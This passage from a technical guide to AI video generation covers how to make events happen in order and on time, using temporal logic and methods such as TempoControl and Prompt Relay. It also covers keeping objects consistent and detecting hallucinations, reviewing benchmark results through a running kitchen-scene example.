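The weight W rises from 0.5 at the first frame to only about 0.54 halfway through the clip, then to 1 at the last frame. The picture of the result therefore guides the action, but the clip doesn't have to jump to match it at the end. Abrupt changes fell to 11 percent, and people rated 38 percent of the clips as good, compared with 22 percent with a first frame alone and 15 percent with both images used in the ordinary way. The method needs an open model.

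**Motion references.** A reference video can show a movement that is hard to describe. In *Causal Dioramas* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 turns the prompt into a rough animation. A program checks the animation against the requirements, such as a dog moving from left to right, and the agent corrects any errors it finds. MiniMax H3 then generates the realistic video with the animation as a guide. The check catches mistakes in the planned action before anyone pays for the final clip, but the video model can still depart from the plan. There is less evidence on how much an ordinary reference clip improves adherence in commercial systems.

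### The towel that falls by itself

The towel's fall is hard to generate because nobody causes it. In most kitchen footage, a towel moves because someone picks it up, so the model may bring the woman back, add a hand at the edge of the picture, or leave the towel where it is. The household tests don't cover this case, since a hand performs the action in all of them, but the poor mechanics scores suggest that a fall without a person will also be difficult.

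The beat can show how the towel's overhang causes the fall:

> The kitchen is empty. The hanging end of the towel sinks and pulls the rest across the shelf. The towel slides over the front edge, drops through the air and lands on the right side of the burner. It comes to rest against the kettle, with one corner touching the flame. Grey smoke then rises from that corner.

The wording rules out the most likely shortcuts. The towel has to cross the space between the shelf and the burner instead of suddenly appearing at the burner, and the smoke has to come from the corner that touches the flame.

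If the woman keeps coming back, the user can generate this beat as a separate clip. If the towel still doesn't fall, supplying a last frame may help, but the video may dissolve to that frame instead of showing the fall.

Another option is to film a real towel sliding off a shelf onto a cold hob and supply the recording as a reference. The fall lasts about two seconds, so it fits within Omni 1.1's 3-second limit for reference videos. The prompt should include an instruction to copy only the towel's movement, because the recording also shows a different kitchen.

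## Making events happen in order and on time

A clip can show every event in the script and still be useless if the events come in the wrong order or at the wrong time. In the kitchen scene, if the smoke rises before the towel lands, it has no cause. If the towel falls at 3 seconds, the woman is still standing next to it and has to ignore it.

### Three levels of precision

A temporal constraint is a requirement on the order or time of events. Khare and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

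- **Untimed:** only the order matters. The woman leaves at some point, and the towel falls after that.
- **Interval-timed:** the event has to happen within a window. The towel lands between 7 and 9 seconds.
- **Strictly timed:** the event has to happen at a given moment. The towel lands at 8 seconds.

The beats in the kitchen script are interval-timed. Even a strictly timed constraint needs some tolerance, because people don't agree exactly on when an event begins. In *MEV*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three people mark the boundaries between events in real videos, and counted marks up to half a second apart as agreeing.

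### Writing constraints in temporal logic

A sentence such as "the towel falls after the woman leaves" doesn't settle whether she may come back. Khare and colleagues write constraints more exactly in Metric Temporal Logic, a formal language that dates from 1990 and describes systems that have to act on time. Its basic units are visual concepts, such as "smoke", that are either present in a frame or absent from it. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". Three operators deal with time:

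| Operator | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G[a, b] p | Always | p is true in every frame from a to b |
| F[a, b] p | Eventually | p is true in at least one frame from a to b |
| p U[a, b] q | Until | q is true in some frame from a to b, and p is true in every frame before it |

The times a and b are fractions of the clip, and an operator without them covers the whole clip. In the 12-second kitchen scene, 7 seconds is 0.58 and 9 seconds is 0.75. If "landed" means that the towel is on the burner, the following formula requires the towel to reach the burner between 7 and 9 seconds, with no smoke before 7 seconds:

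F[0.58, 0.75] landed ∧ G[0, 0.58] ¬smoke

This formula has two loopholes. A towel that lies on the burner from the first frame satisfies it, because Eventually places no condition on earlier frames. So does a clip in which smoke appears at 7.5 seconds and the towel lands at 8.5. A stricter version closes both:

(¬landed ∧ ¬smoke) U[0.58, 0.75] landed

Now the burner must be free of both towel and smoke until the towel lands, and the towel must land within the window. Adding F[0.75, 1] smoke requires smoke in the last beat.

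The woman's exit can take any of the three levels of precision:

| Precision | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Untimed | woman U (G ¬woman) | She leaves at some point and stays away |
| Interval-timed | woman U[0.33, 0.58] (G ¬woman) | She leaves between 4 and 7 seconds and stays away |
| Strictly timed | woman U[0.58, 0.58] (G ¬woman) | She leaves at 7 seconds and stays away |

The inner G applies from the moment she leaves. The untimed formula is also true if the kitchen is empty throughout, so the writer has to add that she is there at the start.

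Once each frame has labels for the concepts, a program can check whether a clip satisfies a formula. But the logic covers only order and time, not causes. If smoke rises after the towel has landed, the clip passes even if the smoke comes from the kettle.

### Putting times in the prompt

The simplest way to request a time is to write it in the prompt. *TempoControl* (Schiber, Lindenbaum and Schwartz, 2025) tested this on open models with 80 prompts in which an object appears in an empty scene at a stated time, such as "at the third second". An object detector checked the frames. The timing score is roughly the average of how often the object is visible when it should be and how often it is absent when it should be, so a clip that shows the object throughout scores about 50 percent.

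The smallest Wan 2.1 model had a timing score of 63.9 percent with the timing words and 65.2 percent without them, so the words didn't help. They also lowered its image-quality score from 60.0 to 53.8. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 did no better, with 64.2 percent. For the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, the timing words raised the timing score from 75.2 to 78.0 percent, but image quality fell from 57.8 to 48.1 and the object was more often missing when it should have been visible.

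Actions were harder to time than objects. In another 100 prompts, a subject had to make a strong movement at a given second. The strongest motion came in the right second in only 18 to 28 percent of clips from five open models. In a five-second clip, random timing would be right about 20 percent of the time, so the requested time had little effect on what these models generated.

### How commercial models handle cut times

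Commercial models do better, at least with cuts. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 250 structured scripts for clips of 4 or 8 seconds. The scripts specified the time span, camera and content of each shot, and the transition to the next. Software located the transitions in the clips and scored how closely they matched the requested times, with a penalty for missing or extra shots. A vision-language model answered questions about the events, and an event got full credit only if it happened in the intended shot.

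| System | Cut timing | Requested transitions present | Right type of transition | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 82.4 | 97.4 | 39.7 | 87.1 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 77.6 | 98.2 | 73.7 | 83.0 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 70.0 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 88.6 |
| Wan 2.6 | 61.8 | 85.1 | 51.7 | 81.9 |
| MiniMax H3 | 59.8 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 51.0 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Kling 2.6 | 31.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 69.8 |
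| MultiShotMaster | 87.0 | 99.4 | 38.5 | 80.6 |

MultiShotMaster, an open research system, receives the length of each shot as a separate input. Kling 3.0 nearly matched it using only the prompt, so a model can learn to follow times written in text. Veo 3.1 produced most of the requested shots and events but timed the cuts much less accurately.

Many of the systems cut mainly when the scene changed. Some general-purpose models left out more of the requested cuts when consecutive shots shared a scene than when the scene changed, by up to 47 percentage points. A model might therefore skip a scripted cut from the whole kitchen to a close-up of the towel.

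A model that times cuts well may still time events badly, because it can cut at any frame, but a towel can't land until it has slipped and fallen. There seem to be no published success rates for commercial models asked to show an event at a given second of a continuous shot, and no timing tests of any kind for Seedance 2.5 or Gemini Omni. For the kitchen scene, which has no cuts, users have to measure event timing themselves.

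### One call per beat

Generating each beat as a separate clip guarantees the order of the beats. It also keeps later beats out of the prompts for earlier ones. The model is less likely to show smoke at 2 seconds if the word "smoke" isn't in the prompt.

The model still determines the timing within each clip, and the joins between clips can be visible. According to *Prompt Relay* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026), an earlier method called MEVG, which starts each clip from the last frame of the previous one, accumulates errors from clip to clip and produces abrupt changes when consecutive events have little in common.

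*LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that need a separate prompt for each scene with systems that take the whole description at once. Its 234 prompts average 249 words and come from real videos of 30 to 60 seconds. One score covers the people, their actions, the background and the camera movement in each scene, and a missing scene counts as zero.

| System | Input | Details shown, in percent |
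|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | Whole prompt | 56.9 |
| Sora 2 | Whole prompt | 54.1 |
| LongCat-Video (best open system) | Whole prompt | 51.0 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | Whole prompt | 47.2 |
| DiTCtrl | One prompt per scene | 45.5 |
| StoryAdapter | One prompt per scene | 36.0 |
| FreeNoise | One prompt per scene | 10.4 |

This is weak evidence against splitting the prompt, because the three methods at the bottom use older and weaker models. A fair test would run the same model with and without splitting the prompt. The benchmark also doesn't measure timing. It does show that even the best systems miss over 40 percent of the details in a long script.

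### Training on timed captions

If video models mistime events because their training captions rarely mention times, adding times to those captions should help. *Mind the Time* (2024) presents MinT, a model that takes one caption for the whole video and a separate caption for each event, with its start and end times.

MinT adds an attention layer that connects the video tokens to the event captions. The layer encodes each event's time span so that video tokens within the span attend most to that event's caption. This attention is strongest at the middle of the span and falls off towards its ends, however long the video is. A simpler design would block all attention to a caption from tokens outside its span.

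Schiber and colleagues point out two drawbacks: MinT needs videos with timed captions, and its training videos centre on human activities. The second may limit how well it handles other prompts, such as one describing a falling towel.

Timed captions are also scarce. Zhu and colleagues compared their dataset, MEV, with 15 others, and only two of those give times for events. MEV contains about 8,000 continuous shots divided into 25,000 events averaging 5.3 seconds. People marked the event boundaries in about half of the videos. A model trained on those boundaries predicted the rest, and people then checked its predictions. Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning Wan 2.1 on MEV improved the transitions between events and gave better results than using a comparison dataset.

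### Prompt Relay

The remaining methods change how the model generates a clip without changing its weights. Ordinarily, a word in the prompt, such as "smoke", can influence any part of the clip. Prompt Relay limits each beat's text to its own part. A general prompt applies to the whole clip and describes the room and the people so that they stay the same from beat to beat.

The method subtracts a penalty from the attention between a video token and the words of a beat:

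penalty = max(0, |f − m| − w)² / (2σ²)

Here f is the token's latent frame, m is the middle of the beat, and w is how far a frame can be from the middle without a penalty. Subtracting the penalty multiplies the raw attention weight by a factor of e^(−penalty). Chen and colleagues set w so that the penalty starts two latent frames before the edge of the beat, and choose σ so that the factor is 0.1 at the edge. The factor is then 1 up to two frames before the edge, 0.56 one frame before it, and 0.006 one frame beyond it.

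The change is gradual because a hard switch at the boundary changes the text abruptly, while the picture still depends on the frames around it. In one example, a man was supposed to eat pasta and a woman was then supposed to walk past, but with a hard switch the woman ended up eating the pasta.

Thirty people compared clips of 20 scenarios, each with three to six events, without knowing which system had made them. In these average ranks, 1 is best and 5 is worst:

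| System | Events in the intended period | Natural transitions | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 with Prompt Relay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 2.83 |
| Kling 2.6 | 1.30 | 4.43 | 2.50 |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.93 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Wan 2.2 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Sora's storyboard feature | 4.67 | 4.60 | 3.67 |

Prompt Relay moved Wan 2.2 from near the bottom to the top of the timing ranking, but the ranks don't measure how often any system got the timing right. The average ranks of the top two systems add up to less than 3, which is impossible in a strict ranking, so the raters must have been able to give ties. Kling 2.6 ranked well despite its poor cut timing in MSBench, perhaps because many of these scenarios take place in a continuous shot.

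### TempoControl

Schiber and colleagues' method, TempoControl, uses a timing mask for each controlled word. The mask is 1 for every latent frame in which the thing the word names should appear and 0 for every other frame. The mask for "smoke" in the kitchen scene would be 0 for the first nine seconds and 1 for the last three.

During the first five denoising steps, the software measures how much attention the word receives in each latent frame. It compares this curve with the mask and adjusts the noisy latent to bring the two closer together, up to ten times per step. The adjustment has three aims:

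- **Shape:** The curve should rise and fall with the mask. The software measures this as a correlation and stops early if it exceeds 0.9.
- **Strength:** Correlation ignores scale, so a curve of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 matches a mask of 0, 0, 1, 1 perfectly, even though the attention may be too weak to make the object visible. A second term therefore strengthens attention where the mask is 1 and weakens it elsewhere.
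- **Focus:** A third term keeps the attention concentrated in one part of the picture. Without it, objects sometimes became distorted, and in one clip a keyboard turned into a laptop.

On the smallest Wan 2.1 model, TempoControl raised the timing score for one object from 63.9 to 83.6 percent. The score rose from 37.5 to 53.2 percent in a harder test, where one object had to be visible throughout and another had to appear halfway through. The share of movements that happened in the right second rose from 19 to 54 percent, the most relevant result for a falling towel.

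Fifty graduate students compared pairs of clips and preferred TempoControl's timing in 62 percent of cases and the ordinary clips' timing in 17 percent. They saw no difference in the rest. Several said differences of one or two seconds were hard to judge.

The method can make clips more static. When Schiber and colleagues used it to keep two objects visible throughout, the share of clips with substantial motion fell from 30 to 19 percent.

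### Temporal Specification Guidance

A mask allows only one timing, whereas a formula can accept any landing between 7 and 9 seconds. Khare and colleagues use formulas in their method, Temporal Specification Guidance, which works as follows in each of the first 15 denoising steps:

1. The transformer makes its two usual predictions, with and without the prompt, and then starts a third, also with the prompt.
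2. During the third prediction, the software reads the attention curve of each concept in the formula and converts it into scores between 0 and 1. A score is high where the concept gets more attention than its average over the clip.
3. The software combines these scores into a single number that measures how well the curves satisfy the formula. "And" and Always multiply scores, while "or" and Eventually add them. Until adds up the scores for every moment at which the event could happen.
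4. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the number would change if each concept got slightly more attention at each moment.
5. It turns the gradient into a bias on the attention, and the transformer completes the third prediction with that bias.

The formula G[0, 0.58] ¬smoke requires that there be no smoke before 7 seconds, and it has no effect on later frames. If the score for smoke is 0.8 at 3 seconds and 0.1 at 5 seconds, the gradients at those times are in the ratio −0.8 to −0.1. The method rescales the gradients so that the largest has a size of 1, and therefore corrects the worst violation most. A bias of −1 reduces the raw attention weight to 37 percent of its value.

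The sampler then adds the difference that the bias made:

new direction = guided direction + μ × (steered direction − prompted direction)

The factor μ makes this addition as large as the contribution of ordinary guidance. Stronger settings didn't improve the results. The method can't control timing more finely than one latent frame, which is a quarter of a second in Wan 2.1.

Khare and colleagues tested the method with 220 prompts, 20 for each of 11 kinds of constraint. The prompts described the timing in words, such as "about one-third of the way through", and the formulas divided clips of five or six seconds into halves or thirds. To pass, a clip had to show each required state for at least half a second in the right part. A vision-language model labelled 21 frames from each clip, which is probably easier than identifying when a brief event happens. Such models are weak at that task. In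 *Moment-Video* (2026), the best open model correctly answered 24.9 percent of questions about momentary events.

| Model | Passed, ordinary guidance | Passed, with the method | Minutes per clip | Minutes per passing clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX 2B | 10.5% | 30.5% | 0.8 → 2.6 | 7 → 9 |
| CogVideoX 5B | 8.6% | 26.8% | 1.8 → 6.1 | 21 → 23 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 15.9% | 31.4% | 1.4 → 2.4 | 9 → 7 |
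| Wan 2.2 5B | 25.0% | 34.5% | 2.4 → 4.6 | 10 → 13 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 35.9% | 46.8% | 24.3 → 35.2 | 68 → 75 |

The last column is the time per clip divided by the share of clips that passed. By this measure, the method saves computing time only for Wan 2.1. With the other models, generating more ordinary clips and discarding the failures would take slightly less time. This calculation assumes every prompt is equally likely to succeed, but the method is more useful for prompts that almost never work, because retrying those achieves little. The method also leaves fewer clips to check.

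Stronger guidance alone doesn't explain the improvement. On 25 of the prompts, doubling ordinary guidance raised Wan 2.1's pass rate from 16 to 24 percent but lowered Wan 2.2 5B's from 24 to 20 percent. With Temporal Specification Guidance, the two models reached 32 and 36 percent, respectively. The method lowered image quality by up to 3 points on four of the models and raised it by about 3 points on the largest.

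The average over the five models hides large differences between kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Example | Ordinary guidance | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states in order | A standing person sits down | 35% | 71% |
| Either of two final states | A sitting dog stands up or lies down | 23% | 66% |
| Change and return | A person sits down and stands up again | 21% | 43% |
| Triggered response | A person walks in, and then a sitting dog stands up | about 15% | 17% |
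| Three ordered entries | A dog, then a cat, then a rabbit | about 10% | 12% |
| Handover with overlap | A horse is joined by a rabbit and then leaves | about 7% | 9% |

The method works well when one thing changes state and barely helps when several things have to come and go. The kitchen scene resembles the difficult cases because the woman has to leave and the smoke is a triggered response, which has to start after the towel reaches the flame.

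Khare and colleagues also ran TempoControl's object tests on the smallest Wan 2.1 model:

| Method | One object | Two objects | Minutes per clip | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 69.4% | 36.1% | 1.3 | 30.5 GiB |
| TempoControl, one adjustment per step | 72.4% | 45.5% | 2.2–2.3 | 79.4 GiB |
| TempoControl, up to ten | 84.1% | 57.5% | 8.1–9.9 | 79.4 GiB |
| Temporal Specification Guidance | 87.0% | 58.1% | 2.0–2.3 | 30.5 GiB |

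TempoControl and Temporal Specification Guidance are about equally accurate, but TempoControl takes roughly four times as long because it adjusts the latent by backpropagating through the whole transformer, which also takes much more memory. Temporal Specification Guidance calculates gradients only for the attention curves.

Prompt Relay and these two methods work only with open models. The tests also used clips of five or six seconds, about half the length of the kitchen scene.

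### Taking the timing from a simulation

A simulation can set the timing exactly and leave only the appearance to the video model. *Toward Social World Models* (2026) describes Zoooo-WM, a system that turns stories into video this way. A coding agent writes a program that places the characters' actions, the objects and the camera on one timeline. For every frame, the program produces a depth map, which records how far away things are, and a semantic map, which marks what they are. The video model receives these maps along with a first frame and a text prompt.

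As with the rough animations in *Causal Dioramas*, a user can correct the planned action before generating realistic footage, but the video may still depart from the plan. The evidence for Zoooo-WM is a set of examples, such as the same movement with two different costumes, with no measurements of timing.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *PyRUA-DataFarm*. They simulated a robot arm doing tasks such as stacking cups, and used MiniMax H3 to make the simulation look like real footage. Outlines extracted from each simulated frame fixed the positions and timing, and photographs supplied the appearance. They generated long videos in pieces, each with a prompt that described only that piece, partly to stop the model from showing later events too early.

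They compared the motion in the finished videos with the simulation. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Motion correlation | Lag, in frames | Jumps per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3, simulation as an ordinary reference video | 0.07 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax H3, outlines only | 0.50 | 0 | 30.2 |
| MiniMax H3, full method | 0.74 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Seedance, through its commercial interface | 0.73 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

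An ordinary reference video barely affected timing in MiniMax H3, so supplying a recording of a falling towel may not be enough. Seedance followed the simulation nearly as well as the full method did, which suggests that users of some commercial systems can also control timing this way. However, the comparison covers only three simulated episodes, the same three on which Zhang and colleagues developed their method.

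For the kitchen scene, someone would first have to simulate a towel sliding off a shelf, and cloth is harder to simulate than rigid objects. Of the five robot tasks, folding a towel cost the most to set up, at $37 in coding-agent fees compared with an average of $21. None of the tasks involved smoke.

### Getting the towel to fall on time

With a commercial model, it makes sense to check the order of events first, because errors in timing are often easier to repair. In the kitchen scene, only the flame moves between the woman's exit and the towel's fall. An editor can slow this pause down if the towel falls a second too early, or cut part of it if the towel falls too late. The fixed camera helps to hide both changes, although a cut may make the flame jump slightly.

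No such edit helps if the smoke appears before the towel falls. If that keeps happening, the user can split the scene at 7 seconds. The first prompt covers the woman and the burner, and mentions the towel only as lying still on the shelf. The last frame of that clip becomes the first frame of the second clip, whose prompt covers the fall and the smoke. This needs only one join, at a moment when the kitchen is empty. Gemini Omni can generate the two parts at exactly 7 and 5 seconds. With Veo 3.1, the user would trim an 8-second clip to 7 seconds before taking its last frame, and then trim a 6-second clip to 5.

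## Keeping people, objects and places consistent, and spotting invented content

Splitting the kitchen scene at 7 seconds works only if the second clip shows the same kettle, towel and tiles as the first. Even within one clip, objects can merge, multiply or vanish. These errors are hallucinations, meaning content that contradicts the prompt or the image, or that appears, vanishes or changes without a cause. Drift is slower: a face or a colour changes little by little, over a clip or from one clip to the next, until it no longer matches the start.

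### Types of hallucination

*HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel company Expedia Group that makes marketing videos from still images and checks them. In travel and property, an invented feature can mislead customers and create legal risks. The system's catalogue lists seven ways objects from the source image can go wrong and three ways new objects can appear. The kitchen examples below are additions.

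| Type | What happens | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Objects merge or pass into each other | The woman's fingers become part of the kettle's handle |
| Splitting | One object divides into several | One kettle stays in her hand while another stands on the burner |
| Unexplained change | Shape, colour or identity changes without a cause | The blue towel turns white as it falls |
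| Merging with the background | An object blends into its surroundings | The shelf fades into the tiles |
| Unnatural movement | An object moves without a plausible cause or against physical limits | The towel hangs in mid-air |
| Disappearance | An object vanishes in plain view | The kettle is gone once the woman lets go of it |
| Garbled text | Words or numbers change, deform or become illegible | The numbers on the control knob turn into squiggles |
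| Natural entry | A new object moves into view in a plausible way | A cat walks in |
| Entry through camera movement | The camera reveals something that the source image didn't show | A pan reveals a second window |
| Abrupt appearance | A new object is suddenly there | A jug appears on the worktop |

Expedia's system looks for any new object, even one that enters plausibly, because it treats the source image as ground truth. A scripted scene needs a looser rule that also checks new objects against the script. The kitchen's first frame has no flame or smoke, for example, but the script includes both. The checker also shouldn't count the woman's exit as a disappearance, because she walks out through the edge of the frame.

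### Why hidden objects come back wrong

A video model stores a towel's colour only as numbers in the latent, in the patches and moments where the towel is visible. It keeps no list of the objects in the scene. Attention lets each patch draw on the others, so the towel usually keeps its colour from one frame to the next, but no component checks that it does.

When something passes in front of an object, the latent for those moments encodes whatever is in front. To show the object again, the model has to reconstruct it from patches further away in time, and it may produce something that fits the scene but doesn't match the original. In text-to-video, the prompt helps little, because "a blue cotton tea towel" could describe thousands of different towels. A first frame narrows the possibilities, but only for the sides of objects that are visible in it.

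*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well video models preserve objects that go out of view. It used 360 real and computer-rendered videos in which the camera turns away from something and then back, while a process such as pouring powder continues. Ten models received the first frame and a prompt, and seven also received camera instructions as numbers or actions. Software then searched for the object in the frames where it should be back in view. The reappearance score is the share of those frames in which the software found the object, multiplied by the software's average confidence, so a perfect score is 1. A vision-language model also answered yes-or-no questions, some about whether the object had kept its identity and state.

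| Model | Reappearance score | Memory questions passed | Camera control, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.58 | 55.6% | 69.9 |
| LingBot-World | 0.38 | 42.1% | 37.4 |
| LTX-Video | 0.33 | 57.0% | 17.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.33 | 36.8% | 29.8 |
| CogVideoX | 0.25 | 42.7% | 12.0 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 0.16 | 36.5% | 17.3 |

LTX-Video passed the most memory questions because it barely moved the camera. The object never left the picture, so the questions didn't test the model's memory. It also came first for smoothness, stable objects and stable depth. A high consistency score means little unless the requested movement took place. For example, a towel in a kitchen clip can keep its colour perfectly just because it never leaves the shelf.

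The kitchen scene avoids most of this difficulty because the fixed camera keeps the hob and shelf in frame throughout. It still arises on a smaller scale when the woman's arm covers part of the hob as she sets down the kettle, and when the towel folds as it falls, hiding some of its surface and revealing other parts.

Software can miss an object that changes while hidden. *GeCo* (2025) tests this with 30 clips in which something covers part of the scene and then uncovers a different object there. Tracking points from frame to frame almost completely failed to locate the change, because a hidden point has no match in the next frame. Comparing the scene's estimated depth located it well, and combining both methods worked best.

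Training can apparently improve how models handle hidden objects. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model to continue a video from its halfway point, using 1.5 million computer animations in which objects pass behind screens, move inside containers, fall or collide. Twenty people compared results from 14 models without knowing which was which. The trained model came third with a rating of 1,680, behind two commercial systems that tied at about 1,724. On the Elo scale used here, a 44-point gap means that the higher-rated system would win about 56 percent of comparisons. That is a close result for a model whose output is only 320 by 192 pixels. The ratings don't measure how often any of the models got the hidden object right.

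### Detecting and repairing hallucinations

The Expedia system looks for hallucinations in four steps:

1. A multimodal model, which can read both text and images, lists the objects in the source image, including small ones such as wine glasses.
2. GPT-4o receives the list, the image and evenly spaced frames from the clip. It gives each of the seven object errors a severity score from 0 to 10 and explains any it finds.
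3. The model also compares each frame with the source image and decides whether anything new has appeared.
4. The clip fails if an error's score is above the limit for its type, or if any frame contains a new object.

Separate programs check blur, contrast, brightness, noise and camera movement. Sakpal and colleagues tuned the limits on 58 clips and tested the whole system on 146 others, which creative experts judged independently. They compared it with two general vision-language models given only a short prompt (Qwen3-VL-8B and Nova 2 Lite) and two programs that rate the quality of ordinary user videos (COVER and DOVER).

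| Method | Share of its approved clips that experts also approved | Share of expert-approved clips that it approved | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALLELUAI | 88% | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 100% | 30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 25% | 74% | 34% |
| COVER | 27% | 33% | 58% |
| DOVER | 20% | 21% | 56% |

These figures imply that the experts approved only about 27 to 36 percent of the clips, depending on which row is used. A program that rejected every clip would have agreed with them roughly two-thirds of the time, so the 88 percent in the first column is better evidence that the system works than the 87 percent. Qwen approved nearly every clip.

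Experts could also reject a clip for blur or unpleasant camera movement, so the low approval rate doesn't measure hallucination alone. Sakpal and colleagues don't report how often each type of hallucination occurred, but they do report that most of the bad clips that weren't caught had small errors in objects.

When a clip fails, a planning agent chooses a repair that suits the error. It tries small changes first, such as rewording the prompt or reducing the camera movement. If the problem persists or is severe, it can switch to another source image or another video model. After each repair, the system generates and checks a new clip, until one passes or the budget runs out.

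Experts accepted 1,126 of the 1,158 clips that passed after this process, or 97 percent. The figure for checking alone was 88 percent, but the clips were different, and Sakpal and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly. They didn't test the same images with plain retries in place of targeted repairs, so how much the repairs contributed is still unknown. They also don't report how many images never yielded an acceptable clip.

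### Prompts designed to cause hallucinations

In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke errors. They wrote prompts in seven difficult styles, tested them on two models, and kept 1,650 of those that caused the most errors. Seven other models then generated clips from these prompts.

For most tasks, a vision-language model examined five frames from each clip and checked that requested things were present and unwanted things were absent. A frame's score is the share of checks it passes, or zero if none of the requested things is present. Suppose the prompt asks for a man, a woman and a chair, and includes misleading text meant to make the video model add a table. A frame with the man, the woman and a table but no chair passes two of the four checks and scores 50 percent.

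| What made the prompt difficult | Luma | Pika | Vchitect-2.0 (best open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally hard content | 63.8 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Irrelevant context | 74.7 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| Misleading context | 78.3 | 72.3 | 47.9 |
| A counterfactual condition | 68.5 | 70.7 | 28.3 |
| A change to a new scene | 45.5 | 53.7 | 46.9 |
| Properties that often occur together | 82.9 | 77.3 | 35.3 |
| Writing in the picture | 59.7 | 41.5 | 59.2 |
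| Average | 67.6 | 63.0 | 49.0 |

The other four models averaged between 35.7 and 45.9. Some of the gap may come from prompt length rather than hallucination. Prompts with misleading context averaged more than 500 characters, and Vchitect-2.0 depends on a text encoder that accepts at most 77 tokens, so it may not have received the end of some prompts.

Every model, including the two best, had difficulty changing to a new scene, which supports keeping the kitchen scene in one continuous shot. Counting was also hard, with an average score below 50 percent. The counting score falls with the size of the error relative to the number requested, so showing three cups instead of two would score 50 percent, and showing two kettles instead of one would score zero.

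All seven models are older than the current commercial systems, and Potter and colleagues selected the prompts for their difficulty. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would add something to an ordinary kitchen. The test also measures disagreement with the prompt more than change over time. A clip that showed the wrong chair in every frame would get the same score in all five.

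### How much of a clip is affected

In *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025), people marked visible faults in 16,356 clips from an earlier version of Sora and two other models. They drew a box around each fault, followed it through the clip, and described it. They could mark at most five faults per clip, so the data mainly cover the most noticeable ones.

| Model | Clips | Faults per clip | Frames with a marked fault |
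|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | Content matches prompt | 0.81 | 32 |
| Sora | Content doesn't match | 1.48 | 76 |
| Pika | Content matches prompt | 1.02 | 32 |
| Pika | Content doesn't match | 1.59 | 48 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Content matches prompt | 0.99 | 18 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Content doesn't match | 1.54 | 27 |

Clips that failed to match the prompt also had more faults, and the faults covered more frames. The frame counts aren't comparable between models, because the clips differ in length. Kang and colleagues don't report whether faults are more common near the beginning or the end, so we can't tell from these figures whether clips get worse as they go on.

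They do help in deciding how many frames to inspect. The Sora clips that matched their prompts averaged about one fault every 40 frames, or every 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. Five frames spread over the 12-second kitchen clip would be more than 2 seconds apart and could miss such a fault completely. Two frames per second would probably catch it, but could still miss a faster change, such as a towel that briefly doubles as it falls.

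Finding the exact spot automatically is much harder. Kang and colleagues trained a detector on clips from their collection and counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped the marked fault by at least 25 percent. The detector's average precision, a score lowered by both missed faults and false alarms, was 13 percent, compared with about 1 percent for random boxes. It fell to 10 percent when the detector processed each frame without its neighbours. The trial used only 1,000 clips, so a larger training set might improve the results.

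### Passing the last frame to the next clip

The simplest way to make footage longer than one clip is last-frame chaining, in which the final frame of each clip becomes the first frame of the next. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Pistachio*, used it to build 4,962 videos for testing software that detects unusual events, such as fires and landslides. The longer videos last 41 seconds, and the process for each is as follows:

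1. A vision-language model looks at a photograph and chooses an event that could happen there.
2. It writes a storyline of seven or eight segments that leads from normal activity to the event.
3. The video model Wan animates the photograph according to the first segment.
4. Wan takes the last frame of that clip and the text of the next segment, and generates the next clip.
5. After the final segment, the software joins all the clips.

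Li and colleagues had tried simpler methods. When they requested the whole video in one call, objects lost their identity, ghostly traces appeared, and the footage strayed from the prompt. Using the same image as the first and last frame of a clip made the motion speed up or stutter as the clip returned to its starting position. When they wrote each prompt as a small change to the previous one, the model continued the existing action instead of starting a new event. Each segment of the storyline therefore needs its own event, as each beat in the kitchen script has.

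The joins look smooth because the frames on either side are nearly identical. But each call receives only one frame from the earlier video. If a woman has her back to the camera in that frame, the model has to invent her face when she turns round. If the towel has faded slightly, the faded colour becomes the starting point for the next clip, and nothing restores the original.

Errors compound when they all go in the same direction, rather than partly cancelling out as random ones do. If every clip made the picture 2 percent yellower, seven clips would make it about 15 percent yellower (1.02⁷ ≈ 1.15). Repeated image editing caused a similar yellowing in the VChain experiments.

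Li and colleagues first discarded the 5 percent of videos that an automatic quality rater scored lowest. Human reviewers then looked for faults such as inconsistent objects and sudden distortions, and accepted 90 percent of the normal videos and 80 percent of those with unusual events. This manual work took about two person-days, but the accepted videos alone run to 29 hours. The reviewers therefore can't have watched all of them at normal speed, and gradual drift is easy to miss in a quick viewing.

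Li and colleagues acknowledge that some characters still change subtly in appearance, though they don't measure how much. They advise against using the videos where a person's identity has to stay constant for a long time.

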